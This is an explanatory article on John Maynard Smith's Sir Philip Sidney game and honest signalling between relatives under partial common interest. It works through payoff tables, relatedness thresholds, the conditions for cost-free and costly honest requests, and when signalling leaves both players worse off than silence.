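# The Sir Philip Sidney Game and Honest Signaling Under Partial Common Interest

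## The game: two relatives, one resource and a request

The Sir Philip Sidney game is a mathematical model of a request for help. The British biologist John Maynard Smith published it in 1991 to work out when an animal should believe another's request for something it has. One player, the signaller, needs a resource either badly or mildly, and only it knows which. The other, the donor, has the resource and can give it away or keep it. Each has a stake in the other's welfare, though usually a smaller one than in its own, so they agree in some situations about who should get the resource and disagree in others. This mixture is called partial common interest.

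The game is named after Sir Philip Sidney, a sixteenth-century English poet and statesman who was wounded fighting the Spanish at Zutphen, in the Netherlands. According to the story, he gave his water to another wounded soldier beside him, saying, "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine."

Although the game is named after a battlefield story, biologists usually apply it to chicks begging for food. A parent that feeds the loudest beggar gives every chick a reason to beg louder than its hunger warrants. If all the chicks exaggerate, the parent can't tell from their begging which are starving and which are only slightly hungry, so it would do as well to ignore them. But if parents ignore begging, chicks waste effort on it, and natural selection should eliminate it. Yet chicks do beg and parents do respond, which raises the question of why parents should listen.

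The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi had offered a general answer in 1975 with the handicap principle, which holds that signals are reliable because they handicap the animal that sends them. His examples came mostly from courtship. A weak peacock cannot support an enormous tail, so a peahen can trust such a tail as a sign of strength. Many biologists, including Maynard Smith, were unconvinced. In 1976 he objected, among other things, that a female who chose a handicapped male would have sons with the same handicap.

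In *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, Grafen (1990) gave Zahavi's argument the mathematics it had lacked. In his model, males differ in a quality that females cannot see, each male chooses how much to advertise, and females guess his quality from the advertisement. Grafen proved, under fairly general conditions, that if such a system is stable, the advertisements are honest, they handicap the males that make them, and a little extra advertising handicaps a low-quality male more than a high-quality one, relative to what each gains by impressing females. The proof takes a fair amount of calculus, and Maynard Smith wanted a version without it. In a 1997 Web of Stories interview, *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, he calls his game a "much simplified version" of Grafen's argument.

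In Grafen's model, the same display costs some males more than others, whereas in Maynard Smith's simpler game a request costs every signaller the same, but some gain more from an answer. A starving chick and a well-fed chick spend the same energy on the same squawk, but the food is worth more to the starving one. Maynard Smith also found, without looking for it, that some requests can be honest at no cost. The game is still used as the textbook illustration of Zahavi's idea, and *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes the two as almost synonymous.

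### The moves and the payoffs

The signaller is needy with probability *m* and healthy with probability 1 − *m*. It learns its own state, then either asks for the resource at a cost *c* or stays silent at no cost. The donor sees whether the signaller asked, but not whether it is needy, and then either gives the resource away or keeps it. The resource cannot be divided.

Payoffs are in units of fitness, which here can mean the chance of surviving. Whoever consumes the resource gets 1, before subtracting any fitness lost by asking. A donor that gives it away drops to 1 − *d*. A signaller that goes without drops to 1 − *a* if needy and to 1 − *b* if healthy, where *a* is larger than *b*. A healthy signaller therefore still benefits from the resource, but less than a needy one does.

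In the standard game, the cost of asking reduces the signaller's payoff whether or not the donor responds. This assumption rules out a form of blackmail that Bergstrom and Lachmann describe in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, which becomes possible if giving reduces the cost of the signal. For example, a chick's screaming may attract a predator, and the chick may stop only when fed. The parent might then feed it to end the noise, even knowing that it was not hungry.

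The table below gives each player's own payoff for every way the game can go. The last two columns add the other player's payoff multiplied by *k*, the relatedness between the two.

| Signaller's state | Signaller | Donor | Signaller's own payoff | Donor's own payoff | Signaller's inclusive fitness | Donor's inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needy (probability *m*) | asks | gives | 1 − *c* | 1 − *d* | 1 − *c* + *k*(1 − *d*) | 1 − *d* + *k*(1 − *c*) |
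| Needy (*m*) | asks | keeps | 1 − *a* − *c* | 1 | 1 − *a* − *c* + *k* | 1 + *k*(1 − *a* − *c*) |
| Needy (*m*) | silent | gives | 1 | 1 − *d* | 1 + *k*(1 − *d*) | 1 − *d* + *k* |
| Needy (*m*) | silent | keeps | 1 − *a* | 1 | 1 − *a* + *k* | 1 + *k*(1 − *a*) |
| Healthy (1 − *m*) | asks | gives | 1 − *c* | 1 − *d* | 1 − *c* + *k*(1 − *d*) | 1 − *d* + *k*(1 − *c*) |
| Healthy (1 − *m*) | asks | keeps | 1 − *b* − *c* | 1 | 1 − *b* − *c* + *k* | 1 + *k*(1 − *b* − *c*) |
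| Healthy (1 − *m*) | silent | gives | 1 | 1 − *d* | 1 + *k*(1 − *d*) | 1 − *d* + *k* |
| Healthy (1 − *m*) | silent | keeps | 1 − *b* | 1 | 1 − *b* + *k* | 1 + *k*(1 − *b*) |

*Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025) uses Maynard Smith's notation, in which *p* stands for *m*, *r* for *k*, *U* for 1 − *d* and *V* for 1 − *b*. In this version, a thirsty player without water always dies, so *a* equals 1. The paper's payoff tables also treat the cost of asking as a fraction of the signaller's survival probability instead of subtracting a fixed amount, so a player with no chance of surviving can't end up with a probability below zero. Bergstrom and Lachmann, citing Maynard Smith, report that the results are much the same either way.

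### Why the donor would ever give

Keeping the resource gives the donor a payoff of 1, and handing it over gives 1 − *d*. A donor that cared only about its own payoff would therefore never give the resource away, however desperate the signaller or convincing the plea, and requests would pose no puzzle. Maynard Smith concedes in the interview that the whole thing looks absurd in Darwinian terms at first sight. He resolved this by making the soldier Sidney's brother, an idea he credits to the biologist W. D. Hamilton.

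Brothers share genes. A gene that disposes its carrier to help a brother can spread through the brother's survival as well as the carrier's own, provided the help does enough good for what it costs. Hamilton's way of keeping the accounts is inclusive fitness. In this game it is a player's own payoff plus *k* times the other player's payoff, where *k* runs from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones and is one half for full brothers or for a parent and its child. Each player acts so as to make this sum as large as possible. (The sum is a shortcut for a full genetic model, and it has limits of its own.)

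Numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose that *k* is 0.5, that a needy signaller loses 0.8 by going without, that a healthy one loses 0.2, and that giving costs the donor 0.3. Leave the cost of asking at zero for now. If the donor somehow knew that the signaller was needy, it would compare two sums:

- keep the resource: 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1
- give it away: 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2

So the donor gives the resource. If it knew that the signaller was healthy, it would keep the resource, because keeping would bring 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, while giving would still bring 1.2.

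A needy signaller gets 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.35 if it receives the resource and 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 if it doesn't, so both it and the donor want it to have the resource. A healthy signaller gets 1.35 with the resource and 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3 without it. The gain is only 0.05, because half of the donor's loss counts against the signaller too. But the healthy signaller still wants the resource, which the donor would rather keep, so it is tempted to pass itself off as needy.

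The size of the temptation depends on *k*. If *k* rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the healthy signaller scores 1.56 with the resource and 1.6 without it. It would prefer that the donor keep the resource, so it has no reason to lie, and an honest request needs no cost to back it up. If *k* falls to 0.3, the donor would refuse even a signaller it knew to be needy. Huttegger and Zollman make the same point in general terms in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, writing that the donor always keeps the resource when the players are distant relatives, that very close relatives want the same outcome, and that the problem of dishonesty arises between these extremes.

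The math does not require *k* to measure shared genes. Bergstrom and Lachmann give mated pairs as another example, since each partner has a stake in the other's survival, and they thank Maynard Smith for pointing out that the model covers any two individuals with an interest in one another's survival. The customary name for *k* is "relatedness", but "stake" would also work. However, both players in the game have the same *k*, which fits full brothers better than it fits partnerships where one side depends more on the other.

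### Strategies

A strategy in this game is a complete plan, fixed before chance moves. For the signaller, a plan has to cover being needy and being healthy. For the donor, it has to cover hearing a request and hearing none. That makes four plans each:

| Signaller | Donor |
|---|---|
| never ask | never give |
| ask only when needy | give only when asked |
| always ask | always give |
| ask only when healthy | give only when not asked |

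The plans in the bottom row look perverse, and Bergstrom and Lachmann left both out. They argued that a request serves only to distinguish needy signallers from healthy ones, so it hardly matters which of them makes it. They also said that giving only when not asked would never be the donor's best plan. Leaving out the two plans reduced the possible pairings of strategies from sixteen to nine.

Leaving out the two perverse plans simplifies the analysis, but it excludes some workable arrangements. If healthy signallers ask and needy ones stay quiet, a donor that gives only to the quiet ones gets every decision right. This inverted code differs from the usual one whenever asking is costly, because the healthy signaller bears the cost instead of the needy one. Huttegger and Zollman count two stable arrangements with perfect communication between clones, whose interests coincide, and the inverted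 code is probably the one that the smaller list misses. Giving only when not asked can also be a good plan in a population where nobody asks, because there it amounts to always giving. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that later theorists came to regard the exclusion of this plan as a mistake. Kane and Zollman keep all eight plans.

### What counts as a stable outcome

A pair of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can invade.

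Evolutionary stability, which Maynard Smith and George Price defined in 1973, is a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium. Suppose that nearly everyone in a population plays one strategy and a mutant plays another. For the common strategy to be evolutionarily stable, the mutant must do worse against the common type than the common type does against itself. If they do equally well, the common type must do better against the mutant than the mutant does against its own kind. A Nash equilibrium doesn't have to meet this second condition. The definition applies to games in which everyone has the same options, but signallers and donors have different ones. The usual solution is to assume that each individual may find itself in either role and has a plan for both. Stability then requires that each player do strictly worse by switching.

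Maynard Smith was interested in the honest pair of strategies, in which the signaller asks only when needy and the donor gives only when asked. If neither player can gain by switching strategy, this pair is a separating equilibrium, meaning that signallers with different levels of need send different signals and the donor can tell them apart. With the numbers above, the pair is not an equilibrium when asking carries no survival penalty, because a healthy signaller could raise its inclusive fitness from 1.3 to 1.35 by asking. Maynard Smith showed that a large enough penalty removes this gain while leaving a needy signaller willing to ask.

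The game can also have a no-signalling equilibrium, in which no signaller asks for the resource and the donor ignores requests. The donor then knows only the average need, so its best choice depends on *m*. In the example above, the donor does better to always give when more than two thirds of signallers are needy, and to always keep the resource when fewer are. In either case, a signaller that made a request would lose *c* and gain nothing.

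In one version of the silent arrangement, the donor always gives. A mutant donor that gives only when not asked would behave the same way, because no request is ever made, so it would earn the same payoff and selection would not act against it. The silent arrangement is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not an evolutionarily stable one, and a biologist looking only for evolutionarily stable strategies could easily miss it. Huttegger and Zollman observe that Maynard Smith's original paper set out to explain why honest signalling would persist once established, and did not consider the other equilibria. They add that both concepts describe a population that is already in place and do not explain how it got there.

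## When an honest request needs no cost

In the first example, a free request invites lying between full brothers but not at a relatedness of 0.8. Where the change happens depends on how large a signaller's loss must be before each player wants the resource to change hands. This threshold is lower for the signaller than for the donor, unless the two are clones. A free request can be honest only when no signaller's loss falls between the two thresholds.

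### Two thresholds

Giving costs the donor *d*, and the donor counts the loss it spares the signaller, *a* or *b*, at the rate *k*. So giving to a needy signaller raises the donor's inclusive fitness when *ka* is larger than *d*, or equivalently when *a* > *d*/*k*. Giving to a healthy signaller lowers it when *b* < *d*/*k*. The donor wants to help the needy and only the needy when

*a* > *d*/*k* > *b*.

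The donor would give to anyone if both losses are above *d*/*k*, and to no one if both are below. In either case, a request can't change what the donor does, because its choice doesn't depend on need.

The signaller, by contrast, counts its own loss in full and the donor's at the rate *k*, so it wants the resource when its own loss is greater than *kd*. A needy signaller wants the resource if *a* > *kd*, and a healthy one prefers to leave it with the donor if *b* < *kd*. When asking is free and the donor gives when asked, the signaller asks whenever it wants the resource.

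The honest pair of strategies therefore has to meet four conditions, but two of them come for free. Since *k* is never more than 1, *kd* is never more than *d*/*k*. Any loss above *d*/*k* is also above *kd*, and any loss below *kd* is also below *d*/*k*. That leaves

*kd* > *b* and *a* > *d*/*k*.

The left-hand inequality means that a healthy signaller cares enough about the donor's loss to go without. The right-hand inequality means that the donor cares enough about a needy signaller's loss to give. Solving both for *k* gives *k* > *b*/*d* and *k* > *d*/*a*, so relatedness has to exceed the larger of the two fractions. Bergstrom and Lachmann derive the conditions for a request of any cost *c*, which they add to the signaller's threshold. Setting *c* to zero gives the same result.

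A signaller whose loss without the resource lies between *kd* and *d*/*k* wants the resource, but the donor would keep it even if it knew the signaller's exact condition. This band of disagreement narrows as *k* rises and disappears when *k* is 1. For a free request to be honest, the healthy signaller's loss, *b*, must lie below the band and the needy signaller's loss, *a*, above it, so *a* must be more than 1/*k*² times as large as *b*. Between a parent and its chick, where *k* is one half, a starving chick must stand to lose more than four times as much as a well-fed one. Between half-siblings, where *k* is one quarter, the ratio must be more than sixteen. The donor's loss from giving, *d*, must also lie between *b*/*k* and *ka*.

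### One example across the range of relatedness

Let *a* be 1, so that a needy signaller without the resource is certain to die, and let *b* be 0.3 and *d* be 0.4. The donor prefers to give to a needy signaller when relatedness, *k*, exceeds *d*/*a*, which is 0.4. A healthy signaller prefers to go without when *k* exceeds *b*/*d*, which is 0.75. These two values divide the range of relatedness into three zones.

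| Relatedness (*k*) | A donor that knows the signaller is needy | A donor that knows the signaller is healthy | A healthy signaller | An honest request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | keeps the resource | keeps the resource | wants the resource | would achieve nothing |
| 0.4 to 0.75 | gives | keeps the resource | wants the resource | needs a cost |
| Above 0.75 | gives | keeps the resource | prefers to go without | is stable at no cost |

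The next table takes one value of *k* from each zone and works out the inclusive fitnesses, with asking free.

| *k* | *kd* | *d*/*k* | Donor gives to a needy signaller | Donor keeps the resource from a needy signaller | Healthy signaller receives | Healthy signaller goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
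| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 1.50 |

At a relatedness of 0.3, the donor does better to let the signaller die. At 0.5, the donor would give to a signaller it knew was needy, but a healthy signaller gains 0.10 by obtaining the resource, so it would ask too, and the donor could not learn from a request whether the signaller was needy. At 0.8, a healthy signaller loses 0.02 by taking the resource, so it stays silent.

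Full siblings, at 0.5, fall in the middle zone, and so do a parent and its offspring. But the 0.75 threshold depends on the values of *b* and *d*, and free requests can be honest between these relatives if the healthy ones have little to gain. If *k* stays at 0.5 and *d* at 0.4, a free request becomes honest once *b* drops below 0.2, as it might for a chick that has already eaten nearly all it can hold.

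In the middle zone, the smallest cost that keeps the request honest is *b* − *kd*, which shrinks as *k* rises and reaches zero at *k* = 0.75. At that point, a healthy signaller scores 1.45 with or without the resource. The honest pair is still a Nash equilibrium, but selection would not remove a healthy signaller that asked.

### Where the three zones break down

When *k* is 1, as between clones, each player counts the other's fitness as fully as its own. Both thresholds then equal *d*, so the donor and the signaller always agree on whether the signaller should have the resource. A cost-free request is honest whenever the information matters, which is when *a* > *d* > *b*. If *a* and *b* are both larger than *d*, the players always want the signaller to have the resource, and if both are smaller, they never do.

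If *b* is larger than *d*, then *kd* can't exceed *b* at any relatedness up to 1, so a healthy signaller always gains by asking, even though its need is mild. If *b* in the example rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the donor still begins to help a needy signaller at a relatedness of 0.4, and between 0.4 and 0.8 an honest request needs a cost. Above 0.8, the donor would give to a healthy signaller too. The donor becomes willing to give to everyone before the healthy signaller becomes willing to go without, so no level of relatedness makes a free request both honest and useful.

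The middle zone can also disappear. If *b* returns to 0.3 and *d* rises to 0.6, a healthy signaller prefers to go without once *k* passes 0.5, but the donor won't help even a needy signaller until *k* passes 0.6. A healthy signaller therefore has no reason to lie at any *k* high enough for the donor to help. This happens whenever *d*² is larger than *ab*, and in such a game a request needs no cost at any relatedness. Maynard Smith's game therefore doesn't always contain a region that illustrates Zahavi's principle.

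### Why the frequency of need does not matter

The probability of being needy, *m*, appears in none of these conditions. The test of stability starts from a population of honest signallers, in which only needy signallers make requests. The donor therefore has no more reason to doubt a request when need is rare than when it is common.

The same thing happens on the signaller's side. Compare an honest signaller with a mutant that always asks. Each one's average payoff is *m* times its payoff when needy plus 1 − *m* times its payoff when healthy. Both ask when needy, so that part of the average is identical and drops out. The remaining parts both carry the factor 1 − *m*, which also drops out, and what remains is the comparison between *b* and *kd*. If healthy signallers are rare, a liar rarely has the chance to lie, but whether lying pays when the chance comes does not depend on how often it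 comes. (The argument needs *m* to lie strictly between 0 and 1, since otherwise there is only one kind of signaller.)

The value of an honest request does depend on *m*. In the example at a relatedness of 0.8, a donor that learned nothing would give if the average loss exceeded 0.5, which happens when more than two sevenths of signallers are needy. If half are needy, this donor would always give, averaging 1.40 while the signaller averaged 1.48. With free honest requests, the donor averages 1.48 and the signaller 1.49. The signaller gains very little, but neither player could do better under any other arrangement, because each gets the outcome it prefers in both states.

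### Maynard Smith's account

In his Web of Stories interview, Maynard Smith explains that in some contexts a request can be honest only if it is costly, "exactly in Zahavi's sense". To his surprise, the algebra also gave "a whole range of circumstances" in which cost-free signals are reliable. He thought this fairly obvious in hindsight, but it had not occurred to him until he built the model.

He attributes this to the absence of conflict. In the contexts he has in mind, the soldier benefits from signalling whenever Sidney would benefit from giving up the water. The example meets this condition when relatedness is above 0.75. The two players don't have to value the water equally. At a relatedness of 0.8, giving it to a needy signaller raises the donor's inclusive fitness by 0.40 and the signaller's by 0.68. Both gain, which is enough to make a free request stable.

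Maynard Smith thought such cases were common. In the next clip from the interview, *An example of a cost-free signal in Drosophila subobscura*, he draws on his early work with fruit flies. Females of this species mate only once, and males cannot force them to mate again. When a male starts courting a mated female, she bends her abdomen towards him and pushes out her ovipositor, her egg-laying organ, and he stops at once. The gesture costs her almost nothing and saves her from harassment while she feeds. He gains nothing by ignoring it, since she won't mate however long he courts.

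This works even if the flies are unrelated, because both save time. But Maynard Smith offers the example only as an illustration, without measurements. He also leaves out the unmated female, who corresponds to the healthy signaller. She has no reason to make the gesture if she wants to mate, but she might have one if she merely dislikes this particular male, which would make the gesture less reliable than he suggests.

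### Why the costly half became the famous one

Maynard Smith's two-page paper *Honest signalling* (1991) introduced the game and let biologists use a few lines of algebra to check a version of the handicap principle, which they had argued about for fifteen years. The result that a cost-free signal can also be honest settled no comparable dispute. Huttegger and Zollman quote the biologists Searcy and Nowicki (2005) as saying that communication between parties with identical interests would not be puzzling. For most readers the puzzle lay in the middle zone, where interests partly conflict, and Kane and Zollman note that the literature usually studies the game there.

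Later descriptions of the game kept this emphasis. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in 1997, credit Maynard Smith with extending costly signalling to relatives, citing his 1991 paper and his 1994 paper *Must reliable signals always be costly?* A University of Maryland lecture slide, *Sir Philip Sydney Game*, lists the honest outcome among the stable ones and adds that it "requires a cost to begging". The slide correctly shows that the cost varies with relatedness but omits that it can fall to zero. As recently as 2025, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi described the model's aim as illustrating the mechanisms that Zahavi proposed.

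The focus on costly signals extended beyond this one game. *Communication and Common Interest* (2013) identifies costly signalling as the main recent approach to honesty between parties with conflicting interests, and calls models with cost-free signals "minor players".

Maynard Smith's own change of mind probably helped as well. He had been a prominent critic of the handicap argument, and once he was persuaded, his game was the obvious thing to cite. Harper, who wrote a book on animal signals with him, says in *Maynard Smith* that he came to accept the argument gradually. Harper adds that Maynard Smith kept arguing for several explanations of reliability even after accepting that costs account for some of it, and the interview supports this.

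### Is a free signal fragile?

Honest signaling may seem unstable if asking and staying silent both cost nothing. A chick could squawk when full, or sit quietly when starving, without wasting any energy. Mutants whose squawking didn't depend on hunger might then build up until a squawk no longer indicated need.

But a wrong signal still brings a wrong outcome, because the donor acts on it. Suppose that everyone in the population is honest, that *k* is 0.8, and that one individual in the running example departs from the arrangement:

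- A healthy signaller that asks receives the resource and scores 1.48 instead of 1.50.
- A needy signaller that stays silent goes without and scores 0.80 instead of 1.48.
- A donor that gives to a silent signaller scores 1.40 instead of 1.56.
- A donor that ignores a request scores 1.00 instead of 1.40.

Every alternative strategy does strictly worse, so the honest pair is evolutionarily stable. Because the signal is free, the whole penalty for deviating comes from the resource going to the wrong relative.

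Hurd, in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games* (1995), reached a similar conclusion for signallers that differ in quality instead of need. They all value the same response equally, so interests conflict, but a display can cost a poor signaller more than a good one. Honesty is stable if displaying would cost a poor signaller more than the response is worth and costs a good signaller less. The good signaller's cost can be zero or even negative, meaning that displaying benefits the animal apart from the response. In such a population, only a mutant that deviates from honest signalling has to bear a cost. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (2001), conclude that field tests should measure the cost of deviating from an honest system, not the cost to honest animals.

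Honesty also does not require the cost to be exactly zero. In the example, at a relatedness of 0.8, honesty is stable at every cost from zero to 0.68, the most a needy signaller would accept to be heard. It would remain stable even if asking gave the signaller a benefit of less than 0.02. A real squawk takes some energy, so a model that worked only for free signals would have little application.

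When asking is free, it costs the same as staying silent, so either can signal need. The inverted code, in which only healthy signallers ask, does exactly as well as the usual one. Each code is stable once it is established, because an individual that used the other would do worse. Silence is informative under both codes. Bergstrom and Lachmann observe that when a donor expects needy signallers to ask, not asking signals health, and a signaller cannot show that it never asks under any circumstances.

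The worry about idle mutants applies better to a population where nobody communicates. If donors ignore all requests and asking is free, signallers that ask only when needy do no worse than those that never ask, so they can become more common by chance. Once there are enough of them, donors that respond to requests do better than donors that ignore them. If requests were costly, selection would remove the early askers. Free requests therefore make silence less secure, though a population may still stay silent for a long time because only chance favours the first askers.

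Cost-free honesty can be fragile because lying may do the signaller little harm. In the example, a healthy signaller loses only 0.02 by lying at a relatedness of 0.8, and even a clone loses only 0.10. Near the edge of the range where cost-free honesty is stable, selection against false requests is weak, and a small change in circumstances can reverse it. If the healthy signaller's loss from going without help rose from 0.30 to 0.33, perhaps because food was a little scarcer, it would exceed *kd*, which is 0.32, and selection would favour lying.

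As a brood of nestlings grows, it may move out of the conditions in which cost-free signalling is stable. *The limits to cost-free signalling of need between relatives* (2003) suggests that such signalling is more likely to be stable early in growth, when parents can more easily meet the brood's demands and chicks are more likely to eat their fill. Later, cost-free signals that still inform the parents are unlikely to last. In the two-state game, *b* is close to zero only for a chick that has eaten its fill.

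Honest cost-free signalling also depends a good deal on the clear gap between needy and healthy signallers. At a relatedness of 0.8, the players in the example disagree about whether to feed a chick whose loss is between 0.32 and 0.50, but the two-state game has no such chick. A third chick with a loss of 0.40 would want food that the parent would rather not give, and could get it by making the same cost-free squawk as a starving chick. Hurd had a related doubt about his own result. He thought cost-free signals of the kind he described were unlikely where conditions and signals vary continuously.

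## What honesty costs when interests diverge

At a relatedness of 0.5, the running example falls in the middle zone, where an asker can gain by lying if asking does it no harm. Maynard Smith's remedy was to make asking reduce the asker's fitness. This keeps requests honest, but the loss can be so large that both relatives would do better if nobody asked.

### The price of a believable request

Suppose that the donor gives only when asked. A healthy signaller that stays silent goes without the resource and has an inclusive fitness of 1 − *b* + *k*. If it lies, it gets 1 − *c* + *k*(1 − *d*). The difference is its gain from lying:

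*b* − *kd* − *c*

The liar avoids its own loss, *b*, but it counts a share of the donor's loss, *kd*, and it pays *c* to ask. Lying stops paying when *c* reaches *b* − *kd*. This is the minimum honest cost, and it equals what a healthy signaller would gain from a successful lie if asking were free. In the example, where *a* is 1, *b* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.4, it comes to 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. (Strictly, the cost must be slightly higher, since at exactly 0.1 a healthy signaller does equally well either way.)

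For a needy signaller, *a* replaces *b* in the calculation, so requesting is worthwhile at any cost up to *a* − *kd*, or 0.8. Requests therefore stay honest at any cost between 0.1 and 0.8. Raising the cost from 0.11 to 0.5 would prevent no additional lies, and needy signallers would bear the extra cost.

Each increase of 0.1 in *k* lowers the minimum by 0.04, because a liar takes the resource from a relative whose loss it shares. The needy signaller's own loss, *a*, does not affect the minimum, which depends on how much a full chick would gain by lying rather than on how close a starving chick is to death. The probability of being needy, *m*, has no effect either, as with free requests.

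### When both players would prefer silence

Bergstrom and Lachmann tested whether the benefit of the information outweighs the fitness lost by signaling. They compared the players' average inclusive fitness when requests are honest with what it would be if nobody made requests.

| Outcome | Signaller | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest requests | 1 − *b* + *k* + *m*(*b* − *c* − *kd*) | 1 − *kb* + *k* + *m*(*kb* − *kc* − *d*) |
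| No requests, donor always gives | 1 + *k*(1 − *d*) | 1 − *d* + *k* |
| No requests, donor never gives | 1 − *b* + *k* − *m*(*a* − *b*) | 1 − *kb* + *k* − *mk*(*a* − *b*) |

In a silent equilibrium, the uninformed donor always gives if the average loss, *ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*, is above *d*/*k* and never gives if it is below.

Suppose *m* is 0.9 and the cost of asking is at its minimum of 0.1, the case most favourable to signalling. The average loss of 0.93 exceeds *d*/*k*, which is 0.8, so an uninformed donor always gives. Honest signalling leaves both players worse off than this. The signaller averages 1.2 instead of 1.3, and the donor averages 1.08 instead of 1.1.

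The loss comes from the fall in the signaller's own payoff. Honest requests let the donor keep 0.4 in the one case out of ten where the signaller is healthy, so the donor's own average payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.64. But nine signallers in ten lose 0.1 by asking, and the tenth loses 0.3 by going without, so the signaller's own average falls from 1 to 0.88. The donor counts half of that fall, or 0.06, which outweighs its own gain of 0.04.

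The result changes when need is less common:

| Probability of being needy (*m*) | Uninformed donor | Signaller: honest requests | Signaller: silence | Donor: honest requests | Donor: silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never gives | 1.20 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.175 |
| 0.75 | always gives | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.125 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | always gives | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.08 | 1.10 |

The signaller averages 1.20 under honest requests whatever the value of *m*. The minimum cost that keeps requests honest leaves a needy signaller that receives the resource no better off than a healthy one that goes without. So whenever an uninformed donor would always give, the signaller prefers silence. The donor shares this preference only when more than five sixths of signallers are needy. When fewer than five sevenths are needy, an uninformed donor never gives, and both players prefer honest requests.

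The donor can also be the one that prefers no signalling. Suppose that *m* is 0.5 and a needy signaller's loss falls from 1 to 0.85. An uninformed donor would never give, so the signaller gains a great deal from being able to ask. But giving to a needy signaller raises the donor's inclusive fitness by only 0.025, less than the 0.05 the donor has already lost because signalling lowers its relative's fitness. The donor still gives, because refusing would not recover that loss.

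When *a* is again 1 and *m* is 0.9, honest signalling leaves both players worse off if relatedness is between about 0.43 and 0.67. If relatedness is between about 0.67 and 0.75, only the signaller is worse off.

Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the example with *m* at 0.9, a signaller that stopped asking would average 0.57 instead of 1.2, because the donor would take its silence as a sign of health. A donor that switched to always giving would average 1.055 instead of 1.08, because it would also give to healthy signallers, while needy ones would still lose fitness by asking. Bergstrom and Lachmann compare this to a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the other expects. Silence is stable for the same reason. They conclude that biologists should not assume a signalling system is beneficial because it is stable, and doubt that costly signalling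 could easily have evolved from silence.

### When need comes in degrees

In 1992, Johnstone and Grafen published a continuous version of the game. Without the resource, the signaller's fitness, *x*, and the donor's, *y*, can each be anything from 0 to 1. All values are equally likely, and each player knows only its own. The signaller chooses how strong a signal to send, and a stronger signal reduces its fitness more. Whoever consumes the resource still has a fitness of 1, before subtracting any loss from signalling.

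A fully informed donor gives when its own loss, 1 − *y*, is less than *k* times the signaller's loss, 1 − *x*. At the honest equilibrium each level of need has its own signal, so the donor is fully informed. The cost must then deter a signaller from slightly exaggerating its need. A slight exaggeration wins over only those donors that were on the verge of giving, whose own loss is *k*(1 − *x*). From such a donor, the signaller would gain 1 − *x* but lose *k*²(1 − *x*) through its stake in the donor. To cancel this gain at every level of need, the cost has to rise steadily with need, and adding up the increases gives

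½*k*(1 − *k*²)(1 − *x*)².

A signaller that would survive without the resource has no signalling cost. When relatedness (*k*) is 0.5, the neediest signaller's cost is about 0.19, and the average cost is *k*(1 − *k*²)/6, or 0.0625.

Without signals, the donor knows only that the average signaller would lose one half, so it gives when its own loss is less than *k*/2. Bergstrom and Lachmann call this guesswork. They compared it with honest signalling and with a donor that never gives:

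| Outcome | Signaller | Donor | Signaller at *k* = 0.5 | Donor at *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor never gives | 1/2 + *k* | 1 + *k*/2 | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| Guesswork | 1/2 + 5*k*/4 − *k*³/8 | 1 + *k*/2 + *k*²/8 | 1.109 | 1.281 |
| Honest signals | 1/2 + 7*k*/6 | 1 + *k*/2 + *k*⁴/6 | 1.083 | 1.260 |

The signaller does better when the donor guesses without a signal if their relatedness, *k*, is below √(2/3), or about 0.816. The donor does better without signals if *k* is below √3/2, or about 0.866. Both players therefore do better without signals at any relatedness below 0.816, which covers full siblings, parents and their offspring, and nearly every other pair of relatives that biologists are likely to study. At a relatedness of 0.5, better information raises the signaller's inclusive fitness by 0.036 and the donor's by 0.010, but the signals lower them by 0.0625 and 0.031. The thresholds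 assume that all conditions are equally likely, and would change under other distributions.

The cost is so high because each signaller's signal must be costly enough to deter the signaller just below it in need from copying it. Every intermediate level of need adds to the cost, however few signallers are at that level. Bergstrom and Lachmann found it disturbing that a very rare kind of signaller could make signalling costly for all the common ones.

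### The cost of honesty and the cost of lying

So far, a given request has cost every signaller the same. Suppose instead that it costs a needy signaller *c*ₙ and a healthy one *c*ₕ. Honesty then requires that

*c*ₕ > *b* − *kd* and *c*ₙ < *a* − *kd*.

Only the cost a healthy signaller would incur by falsely asking for help deters lying. In an honest population, healthy signallers don't ask, so nobody incurs it. Biologists call this the deviation cost and distinguish it from the equilibrium cost, which honest signallers do incur. In Maynard Smith's game, the two are equal by assumption. If they can differ, the needy signaller's cost can be zero or even negative, as Hurd found for displays of quality.

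Removing the equilibrium cost also removes most of the harm in the earlier example. If *m* is 0.9, a needy signaller can ask at no cost, and a healthy one would face a cost just above 0.1, then the signaller averages 1.29 and the donor 1.125. Without signalling they would average 1.3 and 1.1, so the donor now does better and the signaller loses only 0.01.

Hurd's game has only a few signals and responses, but Lachmann and colleagues showed that honest signals can also be free when quality varies continuously, which Grafen's model had seemed to rule out. They start with an extreme case, in which advertising up to one's true quality is free and advertising above it is fatal. Every signaler then advertises its true quality at no cost.

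They go on to show that the cost doesn't have to jump so abruptly. For an honest signaller to gain nothing by exaggerating slightly, its cost must rise exactly as fast as its benefit at the honest signal. This fixes how steep the cost curve is at that point, but not how high it is. The curve can stay almost flat until just before the honest signal and then bend sharply upwards, so that the cost is almost zero for an honest signaller and large for an exaggerating one.

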